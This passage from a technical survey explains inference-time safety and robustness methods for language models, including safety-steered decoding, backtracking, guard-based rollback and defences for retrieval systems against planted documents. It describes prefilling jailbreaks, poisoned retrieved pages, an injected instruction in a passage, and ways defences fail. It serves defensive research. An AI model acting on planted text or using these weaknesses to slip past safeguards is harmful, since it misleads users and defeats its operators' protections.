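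$$\hat{\mathcal{V}}_n(c)=\mathcal{V}_n(k)\cap\mathcal{V}'_n(k),\quad \text{with the smallest } k \text{ such that } |\hat{\mathcal{V}}_n(c)|\ge c$$

Only these shared tokens remain candidates, so the expert cannot force in a word that the original model considers very unlikely. Each candidate $x$ then gets the score

$$F_n(x)=P_M(x)+\alpha\left(P_{M'}(x)-P_M(x)\right)$$

where $P_M$ and $P_{M'}$ are the probabilities from the original and the expert, and $\alpha$ is the mixing weight. Suppose the original gives "Here" a probability of 0.7 and "I" 0.2, while the expert gives them 0.1 and 0.8. With $\alpha=0.8$ the scores are 0.22 and 0.68, so the answer will probably open with "I", as most refusals do. A weight of 1 reproduces the expert's probabilities, and a larger one exaggerates the difference between the models. The system normalises the scores before choosing a token.

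SafeDecoding steers the model away from harmful answers only during the first few tokens, which saves computation and protects the quality of the rest of the answer. It therefore helps little when an answer has already started badly.

According to Howard and colleagues, SafeInfer (2025) first strengthens safety-related signals in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers, by an amount that depends on the context. It then guides the model towards safer tokens. Like SafeDecoding, it uses a fine-tuned auxiliary model and needs at least one pass through the large model for every token.

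Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding replaces the full-size expert with a much smaller one. Wang and colleagues trained the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama to return to a refusal even after a harmful opening. The small model also speeds up the large one through speculative sampling, in which it drafts several tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass.

A small expert creates a problem of its own, because it is also worse at everything else. With one fixed mixing weight, the researchers found that a high value damaged the large model's arithmetic and a low one left it unsafe. Their solution was to change the weight according to how often the two models agree. For each block of $b$ tokens they compute a match ratio

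$$\beta_i=\frac{1}{b}\sum_{n=(i-1)b+1}^{ib} I(n)$$

where $I(n)$ is 1 if the small model drafted token $n$ and the combined distribution accepted it, and 0 otherwise. On harmless questions both models try to help and the ratio stays high. On a harmful one that gets past the large model's training, the small model drafts a refusal while the large model complies, so the ratio drops.

When the ratio is high, the system considers only tokens that appear on both the small and large models' top lists, and it uses a low weight (0.3 for the Llama models). If none of the large model's very top tokens is among them, it uses the large model's list alone. When the ratio is low, the system considers tokens on either list and raises the weight to 0.8. It can then choose a refusal even if the large model assigned it almost no probability.

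The following results are for Llama-2-7B. "Retrained model" means the same model after fine-tuning on examples of responses that start harmfully and then recover. The first four rows are percentages.

| | No defence | SafeDecoding | Retrained model | Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers after 10 prefilled tokens | 33.0 | 33.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Harmful answers after 40 prefilled tokens | 34.6 | 33.3 | 10.0 | 9.7 |
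| Harmless but sensitive questions refused | 20.0 | 28.4 | 29.6 | 20.8 |
| Score on maths problems | 15.9 | 14.6 | 11.6 | 13.7 |
| Time per token, relative to no defence | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

SafeDecoding gave no protection against prefilling, probably because its expert model had learned to refuse at the start of an answer but had not learned to recover later. It also increased over-refusal. For the table, a language model judged which answers were refusals. When the researchers instead searched the answers for refusal phrases, SafeDecoding's refusal rate was 65.6%, which suggests that many answers apologised and then helped anyway.

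Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding came close to the retrained model on safety, refused fewer harmless questions and ran faster than the undefended model. The loss in maths was larger for Llama-2-13B, whose score fell from 32.3% to 26.5%, compared with 31.5% under SafeDecoding. Pairing a small expert with a far more capable model may therefore reduce the larger model's accuracy, and the largest model tested had only 13 billion parameters. On Vicuna, another older open model, the method was slightly worse than SafeDecoding against attacks other than prefilling, possibly because Vicuna and TinyLlama have different conversational styles.

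### Scoring possible continuations

Instead of comparing two models, a system can estimate where each candidate token is likely to lead. Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, define the value of a partial answer as the chance that it will end safely if the model continues as usual:

$$V_t=P\left(r=1 \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_t\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_t$ are the tokens so far, and $r$ is 1 if the finished answer is safe and 0 if it isn't.

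Several earlier methods use the value to reweight every token, multiplying the model's probability $\pi$ by an exponential:

$$\pi_g(y_t)\propto \pi(y_t)\,e^{\lambda V_t}$$

A larger $\lambda$ gives safety more influence. Value-filtered decoding instead removes every token whose value is below a threshold $c$, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_c(y_t)=\frac{\pi(y_t)\,\mathbf{1}\{V_t\ge c\}}{\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\mathbf{1}\{V(y)\ge c\}}$$

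The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Three invented tokens show the difference, with $c=0.5$ and $\lambda=2$:

| Token | Model's probability | Chance of a safe ending | After filtering | After reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The system reweights token A by multiplying 0.6 by $e^{0.4}$, which gives 0.90. The same step gives 1.81 for token B and 0.67 for token C, and dividing each number by the total of 3.38 gives the last column. The risky token, A, still has a probability of about a quarter. If the model then continued as usual, the overall chance of a safe ending would be 0.49 with no intervention, 0.72 after reweighting and 0.91 after filtering.

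Raising $\lambda$ to 10 would cut token A's probability to about 0.1%, but it would also reduce the ratio between the two safe tokens, B and C, from 3:1 to 1.8:1. Filtering keeps the ratio at 3:1. When every likely token is safe, the filter does nothing, so an ordinary answer about annual leave should be unchanged.

In practice the true value is unknown, so a small trained network estimates it from the model's hidden states. The system draws a batch of candidate tokens from the model and takes the first whose estimate passes the threshold. If none pass, it takes the one with the highest estimate.

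On three datasets, the unmodified models gave harmless answers 84%, 76% and 86% of the time. Filtering raised these rates to 93.5%, 93.5% and 92.5%, and controlled decoding, a reweighting method, raised them to 90.5%, 79.5% and 88.5%. Compared with answers from the other steering methods, the filtered answers were closer in meaning to what the model would have written without steering, and about as helpful or more helpful. The methods took similar amounts of time.

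One weakness in this evidence is that Llama-3.1-8B both labelled the scorer's training answers and judged the final results. If it consistently misjudges some kinds of answers, the scorer will have learned the same errors and the test will not have detected them.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, score longer stretches of text. Their system, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget. A cost model charges for every unsafe token, and the system tracks the remaining budget $z$:

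$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-C(y_t)}{\gamma},\qquad z_0=d$$

where $d$ is the starting budget, $C$ the cost of the latest token, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later costs count for less. With $\gamma=1$ and a budget of 10, costs of 2, 3 and 6 would leave 8, then 5, then −1. Once the budget is gone, the answer receives a very large penalty, however useful it is. The usual alternative is to subtract a weighted safety penalty from a usefulness score, which allows a sufficiently useful answer to outweigh its own harm.

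InferenceGuard generates several candidate blocks of text, scores them, keeps the best and repeats. If the cost model can score only complete answers, a trained critic uses the language model's hidden states to estimate whether a partial answer will stay within the safety budget and how useful it will be. With InferenceGuard, Alpaca-7B, which has no safety training, stayed within budget in 91.04% of its answers. Beaver-7B-v3, which has safety training, stayed within budget in all of its answers and scored higher for usefulness than with any competing method. InferenceGuard needs more computation per answer than ordinary sampling because it generates text that it then discards.

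### What the guarantees assume about the scorer

Both papers prove results about safety that an operator could easily read too much into. The theorem by Ji and colleagues shows that the best possible policy for their penalised problem stays within the budget with probability one, provided that some policy can. It assumes that costs are never negative, and it counts an answer as safe if the cost model assigns it little or no cost. The working system only approximates the best policy, using a learned critic and a limited search, which is why 9% of Alpaca's answers exceeded the budget. The researchers left attacks on the model to future work.

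Einbinder and colleagues prove two things about the true value $V$. Filtering can't make the expected safety of an answer worse, and the system will disturb only a limited share of answers that would have been safe. If $p$ is the chance that the model answers a prompt safely with no intervention, that share is at most

$$\alpha(c)=\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1-p}{p}\right]$$

with the average taken over prompts whose answers turn out safe. If $p$ is 0.9 for every prompt, a threshold of 0.5 disturbs at most 11% of safe answers, and a threshold of 0.3 at most 5%.

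The proof tracks the odds against a safe ending, $(1-V)/V$. With $p=0.9$, these odds start at one to nine, and the filter acts if they rise ninefold to one to one. Among answers that end safely, the odds do not rise on average, so Ville's inequality limits the chance of a ninefold rise to at most one in nine.

This argument fails when the scorer is learned. The researchers address this by calibrating the threshold on a sample of safe answers, so that the filter would have interfered with no more than a chosen share of them. In their tests, the measured rate of interference with safe answers was close to the target. But calibration requires new prompts to resemble those in the sample, and it limits only unnecessary interventions, not how many harmful answers get through.

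The effect of scoring errors depends on their size. In the example with three tokens, the scorer could be wrong by almost 0.3 on every token without changing the filtered result, because every true value is at least 0.3 away from 0.5. Under reweighting with $\lambda=2$, errors of that size could shift up to 29% of the probability. But if the scorer gave token A a value of 0.6 instead of 0.2, the filter would restore the token's full probability, which is also 0.6, and the answer would be as risky as without a defence.

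When the researchers added random noise to the scores to test smaller errors, filtering beat controlled decoding in 14 of 15 comparisons. Several of these leads are too small to mean much, given standard errors of around two percentage points. Random noise is also a mild test, because its errors tend to cancel out from one token to the next. A scorer that consistently overrates harmful text on one subject would do more damage.

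### Undoing text

Choosing tokens to avoid harm requires predicting it before it appears. Backtracking is based on the idea that harm may be easier to recognise after a few words. Zhang and colleagues trained models to produce a reset token when an answer turns unsafe. The system then discards the answer up to that token and shows the user only what follows.

Training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from triples of a prompt $x$, an unsafe answer $y^-$ and a safe answer $y^+$ by minimising

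$$-\log p\left(\rho\oplus y^+\mid x\oplus \mathrm{prefix}(y^-)\right)-\log p\left(y^+\mid x\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the reset token and $\oplus$ joins pieces of text. The first term rewards the model for resetting after an unsafe beginning, and the second for answering safely from the outset. The unsafe beginning appears only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write it. In the second stage, the model learns from pairs of answers to prefer a reset after unsafe text and no reset after safe text.

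The second stage was essential. After the first, Llama-3-8B used the reset token on only 0.2% of the harmful test prompts and was barely safer. After both stages, it used the token on 49.9% of them and gave unsafe answers 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for the same model trained without resets. Gemma-2-2B's rate of unsafe answers fell from 10.8% to 6.1%. Scores on a standard chat benchmark, used to measure general ability, rose slightly for Llama and fell slightly for Gemma.

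Because Llama would have answered only about 5% of these prompts unsafely, most of its resets were false alarms. They made the user wait about one second longer for the first useful word and cut the number of useful tokens per second by about 12%. An operator can reduce this slowdown by subtracting a fixed amount from the reset token's logit. Subtracting 5 removed most of the delay with little loss of safety, but subtracting 20 doubled the rate of unsafe answers. On ordinary questions, the models almost never reset.

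Resets were most effective against prefilling, reducing Llama's share of harmful answers from 85.0% to 2.6%. With random sampling at a temperature of 1, the model gave unsafe answers to 14.4% of the prompts without resets and 2.8% with them. After ten attempts at each prompt, however, the model with resets had still given at least one unsafe answer to 16% of the prompts.

A full reset discards a long, useful answer even if only one sentence is offensive. *BSAFE* (Sel, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained models to mark the faulty passage, repeat it, write a replacement and continue. Each safety policy has its own marker, so an operator could make medical-advice corrections rarer in a system for medical researchers without affecting hate-speech corrections. In tests with prefilled answers that began well and then turned toxic, Gemma-2-2B's share of harmful continuations fell from 58% to 6%.

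Repeating the faulty passage takes time, so Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, replaced the repetition with a command to delete a given number of tokens. They also found that a model trained on BSAFE's data lost 71.8% of comparisons with an ordinary version of itself. This loss of quality disappeared when they used new training examples, made by inserting harmful passages into good answers that the model had written.

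They then added reinforcement learning, in which a second language model, the critic, scored complete answers. It gave 1 point for a safe answer or a successful correction. It deducted 1 point for an unsafe answer with no attempt at correction, 0.5 for a needless deletion and 0.2 for a failed correction. The penalty for needless deletions is meant to prevent the kind of false alarms that slowed down the models with reset tokens.

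The resulting models gave harmful answers to 1% to 2% of harmful user queries, compared with 24% to 28% for the ordinary versions. Their scores in maths and general knowledge barely changed. When the researchers blocked the deletion commands in one model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 1% to 18%, so most of the gain came from deleting text and a small part from better first attempts. With a much weaker critic, the rate was 2% to 4%. Training took about 800 GPU hours per model.

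### Rolling back with a buffer

*CARE* leaves the model's parameters unchanged and uses a separate guard model to detect harm. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) began by observing that steering every token greatly reduces answer quality. To steer Qwen2.5-7B, they subtracted the logits of an uncensored version, scaled by a weight $\alpha$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 reduced the share of harmful answers from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score of answers that had needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to nearly zero.

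CARE therefore intervenes only when something goes wrong:

1. The system holds back the latest $b$ tokens in a buffer and shows the user only the text before them.
2. Each time the model has written another $b/2$ tokens, the guard checks the query and the answer so far.
3. If the guard finds harm, the system deletes the buffer and returns the model to its state from $b$ tokens earlier.
4. The model writes a replacement under some form of steering, and the guard checks again, up to a fixed number of attempts.

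The researchers' own steering method prompts the model to criticise what it has just written. The criticism becomes part of the answer and steers it in a safer direction. The results below are for a buffer of 40 tokens and up to five attempts. Quality is the percentage of comparisons won against GPT-4o, and waiting is the average number of tokens for which the user sees nothing new.

| Method | Harmful answers (%) | Quality (%) | Waiting (tokens) |
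|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back and simply try again | 10.06 | 58.34 | 66.15 |
| Roll back and subtract the uncensored model's logits | 4.57 | 49.63 | 57.71 |
| Roll back and self-criticise | 4.53 | 55.95 | 57.06 |

Retrying alone helped little, since the same prompt and opening tend to produce similar answers. Self-criticism cut harmful answers by more than half but lowered quality by 2.4 points compared with retrying.

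Most of the wait comes from the initial 40 tokens needed to fill the buffer, which delay every user, even those with harmless questions. A larger buffer improves safety much more than extra attempts do. At a wait of about 120 tokens, larger buffers cut harmful answers to roughly 1%, while the rate levelled off at around 4.5% with extra attempts and a small buffer. Quality declined gradually in both cases. A larger buffer presumably helps because it can remove the whole passage that led to the harm, including the part that the guard had not yet flagged.

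CARE resembles classifiers that monitor streamed answers and stop harmful ones, except that the user receives a continuation instead of a sentence cut off partway. It can detect harm no better than its guard does.

### Keeping refusals at high temperature

Some systems sample at a high temperature to get varied text, or draw several answers and combine them. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, so a refusal that was the most likely opening becomes less certain. Howard and colleagues compared sampling at a temperature of 2 with greedy decoding in seven models. On average, 91.9% of the prompts that a model refused under greedy decoding were still refused at the higher temperature. With ten samples per prompt, 14.5% to 38.2% of the refused prompts, depending on the model, received at least one coherent answer that did not refuse.

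Refusal-gated decoding first generates text greedily and compares it, token by token, with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the system discards it and samples from the original prompt at a high temperature. If the match continues to the end, the user gets the greedy refusal. Most answers diverge from the list within a few tokens, and the system reuses its stored computations for the prompt instead of processing it twice.

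The method raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added 2.2% to 4.3% to the typical response time for answered prompts. A variant that usually predicts the refusal from the model's hidden state added at most 0.5%. At least 98.1% of answered prompts kept normal high-temperature sampling. Sorting prompts with the Shieldstral classifier preserved a similar share of refusals, but on one benchmark it kept only 47% to 60% of answered prompts at the high temperature and used greedy decoding for the rest.

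Refusal-gated decoding doesn't make the underlying model more cautious. The system still answers any harmful request that the model answers under greedy decoding, and a mistaken refusal of a harmless question becomes permanent. A system that answers factual questions from documents rarely needs a temperature of 2, so lowering the temperature is the simpler remedy for most operators.

### Access to the model and to documents

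These methods differ greatly in what the operator has to prepare and control.

| Method | Preparation | Access needed while answering |
|---|---|---|
| SafeDecoding | A safety-tuned copy of the model | Both models' token probabilities |
| SafeInfer | A fine-tuned auxiliary model | Hidden states and token probabilities |
| Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding | A small expert with the same vocabulary | Both models' token probabilities |
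| Value-filtered decoding | A trained scorer and a sample of safe answers | Hidden states and control of each token |
| InferenceGuard | A cost model and usually a trained critic | Hidden states, logits and control of sampling |
| Reset and deletion tokens | Further training of the model itself | A filter that removes deleted text |
| CARE | A guard model | The model's stored state, so that it can go back |
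| Refusal-gated decoding | A list of refusal openings | Greedy text, plus hidden states for the faster variant |

An operator who reaches the model through a company's API can use few of these methods. The main exception is the basic form of refusal-gated decoding, which the operator could imitate with two calls. The first would be short and run at temperature zero, and if its output didn't begin with a refusal, the second would run at the intended temperature. This would be somewhat slower than the original method unless the provider reuses its work on the prompt. The operator can use resets and deletions only if the provider has trained them into the model.

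None of the experiments with these methods put retrieved documents in the prompt, which is a more serious gap for retrieval systems. The researchers used bare questions, sometimes with an attack added. Their results can't be applied directly to systems that retrieve documents, because the documents change both how readily the model refuses and the internal activity that several of the methods measure.

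Some likely difficulties follow from how the methods work. A scorer trained on hidden states from short prompts may misjudge those from a question with five passages, and its calibrated threshold no longer has the same meaning. In Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding, a small expert that reads long documents poorly could disagree with the large model on harmless questions, which would lower the match ratio and trigger the cautious mode. Refusal-gated decoding can't restore a refusal once an on-topic page has made it less likely than an answer. Its list of refusal openings may also miss those typical of retrieval systems, such as a statement that the documents don't cover the subject.

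CARE has fewer parts that depend on the form of the prompt. Its guard receives the query and the answer without the documents, which avoids the unstable verdicts that She and colleagues found when they added documents to a classifier's input. But the documents stay in the model's prompt after a rollback and could lead the model to generate the same content again.

Operators who can fine-tune the model can instead train it jointly on safety and search, an approach supported by direct evidence from Zhan and colleagues' tests with retrieval. Those who can't could repeat the baseline test with the decoding method switched on to see whether the gains persist.

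## Decoding methods that limit what retrieved documents can do

Steering a model towards refusals does not stop a planted page from misleading Alice about half-days, because a safety scorer would not flag the false answer. Other decoding methods limit how much the retrieved documents can influence the answer.

These decoding methods aim to make the model follow its documents, which are often newer than its training data, to make it resist false documents, and to stop it from repeating private text. These aims can conflict, because a model that follows its documents more closely will also follow a planted page more closely, and may copy more of a patient's record.

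### Following the documents

Models sometimes ignore a document that contradicts what they learned in training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, gave the model LLaMA a text listing Argentina's three World Cup wins, and it still answered that Argentina had won two. Their remedy, context-aware decoding, runs the model twice at every step, once with the documents and once with the question alone. If $z_c$ is the list of logits with the documents and $z_0$ the list without them, the system samples from

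$$\mathrm{softmax}\left((1+\alpha)\,z_c-\alpha\,z_0\right)$$

With $\alpha=0$ this is ordinary decoding, and a larger $\alpha$ amplifies the documents' effect. Shi and colleagues used 0.5 for summaries and 1 for questions whose documents contradict the model's knowledge. In terms of probabilities, each token gets the score $p_c\,(p_c/p_0)^{\alpha}$, which boosts tokens that the documents made more likely.

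Suppose LLaMA gives "two" a probability of 0.9 and "three" 0.1 without the document, and 0.6 and 0.4 with it (the figures are invented). Greedy decoding still picks "two" with the document. With $\alpha=1$, the scores are $0.6^2/0.9=0.4$ and $0.4^2/0.1=1.6$, and normalizing them gives "three" a probability of 0.8.

The researchers tested this on NQ-Swap, a set of questions whose documents have the right answer replaced with another name. LLaMA-30B gave the document's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with context-aware decoding. For FLAN-T5-11B, which was trained to follow instructions, the rate rose only from 73.0% to 77.1%, and accuracy on the original documents fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

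Newer models show the same trade-off. Lee, Park and Lim (2026), in *Two Views, Two Strengths*, found that context-aware decoding raised the average score of six models by 7.8 points on altered passages but lowered it by 2.1 points on ordinary ones. The formula penalises words that are already likely without the passage, including answers the model knows. If the passage moves the right answer from 0.8 to 0.7 and a wrong word from 0.05 to 0.2, then with $\alpha=1$ the wrong word scores higher, at 0.80 against 0.61. In one test, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered "1960" to a question about Olympic hockey under ordinary sampling, but under context-aware decoding it replied that the passage did not provide the answer.

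### Three refinements from 2026

Factorized contrastive decoding, the method that Lee, Park and Lim propose, starts from a flaw in the comparison. Asking the question alone removes the passage, but it also removes the instruction to use the passage. The new method changes one at a time:

$$s=\ell+\gamma_D(\ell-\ell_D)+\gamma_E(\ell-\ell_E)$$

Here $\ell$ is a token's log-probability under the full prompt, $\ell_D$ is its log-probability when the instruction tells the model to ignore the passage, and $\ell_E$ is its log-probability when an unrelated passage replaces the real one. Changing the instruction mainly has an effect when the passage contradicts the model, so the researchers could give this change a higher weight ($\gamma_D=1$, compared with $\gamma_E=0.5$) with little harm to results on ordinary passages.

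Tao and Agrawal (2026), in *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, switch between modes instead:

$$z=\begin{cases} z_0 & \text{if } J\le\tau \text{ and } m_0\ge\kappa_0\\ z_c & \text{otherwise, if } m_c\ge\kappa_c\\ z_{\text{contrast}} & \text{in all other cases}\end{cases}$$

Here $J$ measures how much the documents change the next-token probabilities, and $m_0$ and $m_c$ are the most likely token's lead over the second most likely, without and with the documents. The thresholds are $\tau$, $\kappa_0$ and $\kappa_c$, and $z_{\text{contrast}}$ comes from a method like context-aware decoding. If the documents change the probabilities little and the model is already sure without them, the system ignores the documents. In one example, a passage about US relations with China mentioned an announcement in 1978. Three contrastive decoders wrongly answered that relations were normalised that year, while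 the switching method kept the model's correct answer, 1 January 1979.

The third method, from *Accept or Repair* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), checks an ordinary answer before changing anything. It keeps a short answer if the answer's exact words appear in the passage. Otherwise, it tries up to two contrastive replacements. It also has the model answer the question without the passage, and rejects a replacement that repeats this answer when the passage favours another.

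The two papers by Lee's group used the same six models and test questions, so their results can go in one table. The first two columns of figures give the change, in points, from ordinary sampling.

| Method | Passages with altered facts | Ordinary passages | Tokens processed, relative to sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-aware decoding | +7.8 | −2.1 | 1.18 |
| No-worse decoding | +0.3 | +0.1 | 1.18 |
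| Factorized contrastive decoding | +7.2 | +0.8 | 3.1 |
| Accept-or-repair | +12.5 | +2.3 | 1.71 |

No-worse decoding avoided the damage largely because it behaved like ordinary sampling. Accept-or-repair did best on both kinds of passage, and it turned only 4 of 24,639 correct answers on ordinary passages into errors. But its word-matching test suits short factual answers, and a long answer that paraphrases several documents would need a different check.

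### Why a hostile document gains too

The context-aware formula does not depend on whether a document is true. Suppose "two" had been correct in the World Cup example and "three" had come from a planted page. Under greedy decoding, the page would not have changed the answer. Context-aware decoding would have raised the planted answer's probability from 0.4 to 0.8, and the attack would have succeeded.

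The benchmarks reward models for repeating false statements from altered passages, so a gain of 7.8 points on these passages means that the models did so more often. This fairly tests whether a model will accept a correction, but it also measures how easily a planted page can mislead the model. *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026) describes earlier contrastive methods for conflicts between retrieved text and a model's own knowledge as uniformly context-aware. Lee, Park and Lim advise operators to check passages from sources they don't control before using their method.

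Models can be very easy to mislead even without amplification. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), a study of health questions, Llama-3-8B agreed with the correct answer 81.6% of the time with no document, 93.9% with a helpful one, and 0.4% with the most damaging kind of adversarial document.

The refinements offer little protection against planted false pages. No-worse decoding ignores a document that barely changes the probabilities, but a persuasive false page changes them a lot and leaves the model confident, so the system uses it. Accept-or-repair accepts any answer a planted page contains, and may reject a true answer because it came from the model's training. These methods therefore suit a collection the operator controls, when applied after access checks and injection screening.

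### Adding up separate predictions

In an ordinary system, all the documents share one prompt, so one corrupted document can affect how the model uses the rest. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevent this with a system named RobustRAG. Its decoding version works as follows:

1. The system puts each passage in a separate prompt with the question, and drops those from which the model would almost certainly reply that it doesn't know.
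2. The model computes next-token probabilities for every remaining prompt, and the system adds them up.
3. If the leading token's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than a threshold $\eta$, the system picks that token. Otherwise it uses the token the model would choose without documents.
4. The chosen token joins every prompt, and the process repeats.

Suppose there are five passages and the required lead is 1. Each uncorrupted passage gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B a probability of 0.1, while each corrupted passage gives token B a probability of 1.0.

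| Corrupted passages | Total for A | Total for B | A's lead | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | A |
| 1 | 3.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | A |
| 2 | 2.4 | 2.3 | 0.1 | The model's token without documents |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.2 | −1.6 | B |

A probability can't exceed 1, so a corrupted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, whatever the passage contains. With three corrupted passages, B leads by more than the threshold, and the system picks it.

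### What the certificate promises

This cap makes it possible to prove what an attacker cannot do. Let $L$ be the leading token's lead among the honest passages that remain, and $k'$ the number of corrupted ones. Xiang and colleagues prove three results for each step:

- If $L>\eta+k'$, the system always picks the leading token.
- If $|\eta-k'|<L\le\eta+k'$, it picks either the leading token or the model's token without documents.
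- If $0<L\le\eta-k'$, it always picks the token without documents.

In all other cases there is no guarantee. With one corrupted passage in the example, the four honest passages give A a lead of 2.8, which is more than $1+1$, so the system is certain to write A. With two corrupted passages, the lead is 2.1, which lies between 1 and 3, so an attacker can force the fallback but can't make the system write B. With three, the lead of 1.4 is too small for any guarantee.

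To certify a whole answer, the researchers follow every possible choice at every step, collect all the answers that could result, and score the worst. They tested Mistral-7B on 100 questions from RealtimeQA. Each question came with ten web passages, at most one of them corrupted. The certified accuracy was 37%, meaning that the answers to 37 questions would be correct whatever an attacker wrote in the corrupted passage, even if the attacker had full knowledge of the defence.

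Actual attacks did less damage than the worst case allows. An instruction planted in one passage reduced the ordinary system's accuracy from 69% to 5%, and RobustRAG's from 62% to 57%. Another version of RobustRAG counts keywords in the separate answers instead of adding probabilities, so it also works through an API. It scored 71% without an attack and had a certified accuracy of 38%.

The certificate requires useful, uncorrupted passages to outnumber corrupted ones. Uncorrupted passages that are irrelevant don't help. With five of the ten passages corrupted, the keyword version's certified accuracy was zero. The calculation also requires the correct answer and a set of uncorrupted passages, so it can measure a system on test questions but can't certify the answer to a live question.

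The fallback is limited by what the model learned in training. Llama-2-7B answered 2% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly without documents and 61% with them, so Xiang and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0 for short answers. They used 1 or 4 for biographies, where the model can often predict the next word from the sentence so far.

### Questions that need several passages

Answering Alice's original question requires both the leave policy and her personnel file. RobustRAG puts each in a separate prompt, so no single prediction can draw on both. It also relies on a majority of honest passages, but only one passage contains her balance. With the probabilities in the example, one honest passage gives A 0.8, and one corrupted passage brings B to 1.1, so B scores higher.

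Results in *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) suggest that this loss of accuracy can be large. Without an attack, RobustRAG reduced Mistral-7B's accuracy from 73% to 57% on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions draw on two paragraphs, but raised it from 82% to 87% on MS-MARCO, a set of search questions.

Xiang and colleagues' RobustRAG can put several passages in each prompt. With groups of three, it no longer lost any accuracy on RealtimeQA, but its certified accuracy fell because one corrupted passage affects a whole group. They also suggest splitting a complex question into simpler ones and running RobustRAG on each, but leave this to future work.

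### Filtering documents that disagree

RAGSentinel removes suspect documents and gives the rest to the model together, so the model can still combine them. It uses a separate encoder model to measure how each document changes the representation of the question. If $h_0$ is the encoder's hidden state for the question alone and $h_i$ is its state for the question with document $i$, the change is $\delta_i=h_i-h_0$.

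The system keeps the dimensions that respond most, shortens unusually long shifts, and subtracts the average shift to remove what the documents share because they are on the same topic. It then finds the geometric median of the remaining vectors $z_i$:

$$c=\arg\min_x\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert x-z_i\rVert_2$$

The point $c$ has the smallest total distance to all the document vectors, and a minority of extreme vectors can't move it arbitrarily far. The system scores each document using the angle between its vector and $c$ and its distance from its nearest neighbours. It then drops the outliers and keeps at most half of the documents, so at most five out of ten.

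Quan and colleagues compared RAGSentinel with five other defences. The figures below are percentages for Mistral-7B on 100 HotpotQA questions, with one planted document among ten. Attack success is the share of questions to which the model gave the attacker's answer.

| Defence | Approach | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 73 | 38 | 60 |
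| InstructRAG | Guides the model to resist misleading text | 71 | 43 | 52 |
| CrAM | Checks documents against one another | 70 | 34 | 57 |
| AstuteRAG | Reconciles documents with the model's knowledge | 68 | 67 | 17 |
| TrustRAG | Reconciles documents with the model's knowledge | 68 | 68 | 17 |
| RobustRAG | Adds up separate predictions or keywords | 57 | 57 | 30 |
| RAGSentinel | Filters outlying documents | 68 | 63 | 9 |

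RAGSentinel was best at keeping the model from giving the attacker's answer, while TrustRAG gave more correct answers under attack. RAGSentinel took about a second per question, roughly a third of RobustRAG's time. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, RAGSentinel lowered accuracy when there was no attack, from 76% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 86% to 72% on MS-MARCO, which is a serious drawback if attacks are rare.

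RAGSentinel also has a proof that it removes every planted document, but the proof needs a stronger assumption than RobustRAG's. Planted documents must be in the minority, and their vectors must also be far enough from those of the legitimate documents. An operator can't check this without already knowing which documents are false. In tests, the attack success rate stayed below 14% with two planted documents, but with four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one.

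Attackers who knew the algorithm did only slightly better, reaching 11% on HotpotQA. But they had no access to the encoder, and Quan and colleagues leave attacks that do as an open problem. The default encoder, BGE-M3, is public, so an attacker could guess which encoder the operator uses.

Documents that agree with each other can also be wrong. If the company changes its leave policy and four old pages remain in the collection, the one correct page may be the outlier. Alice's personnel file may also be an outlier because it differs from the policy pages around it. The operator still has to remove outdated pages and may need to exempt trusted sources from the filter.

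### Adding noise to protect private text

A model can also do harm by repeating an accurate document too closely. With ordinary decoding, a medical AI assistant that is asked to repeat its context can copy a patient's words. Filters for personal data can search the finished answer for names and numbers, but they may miss a description of an illness that contains neither.

Differential privacy limits how much any one document can change a system's output. A randomised system $M$ has this property, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, if

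$$P[M(\mathcal{D})\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P[M(\mathcal{D}')\in E]+\delta$$

for every set of outputs $E$ and all collections $\mathcal{D}$ and $\mathcal{D}'$ that differ in one document. Leaving aside $\delta$, a small allowance for failure, $\varepsilon=0.1$ means that adding a patient's record can make no output more than about 1.1 times as likely. With $\varepsilon=8$, the factor is almost 3,000.

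*Privacy-Aware Decoding* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise to the logits. The system first scales down the logit vector if its norm exceeds a limit $C$, so that changing one document can move the vector by at most $2C$. It then adds minimal noise if the most likely token has a high probability and a clear lead over the others. Otherwise it adds more, especially when the probabilities are evenly spread or the answer has just begun.

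The privacy loss adds up over the set $\mathcal{P}$ of tokens that receive the larger noise:

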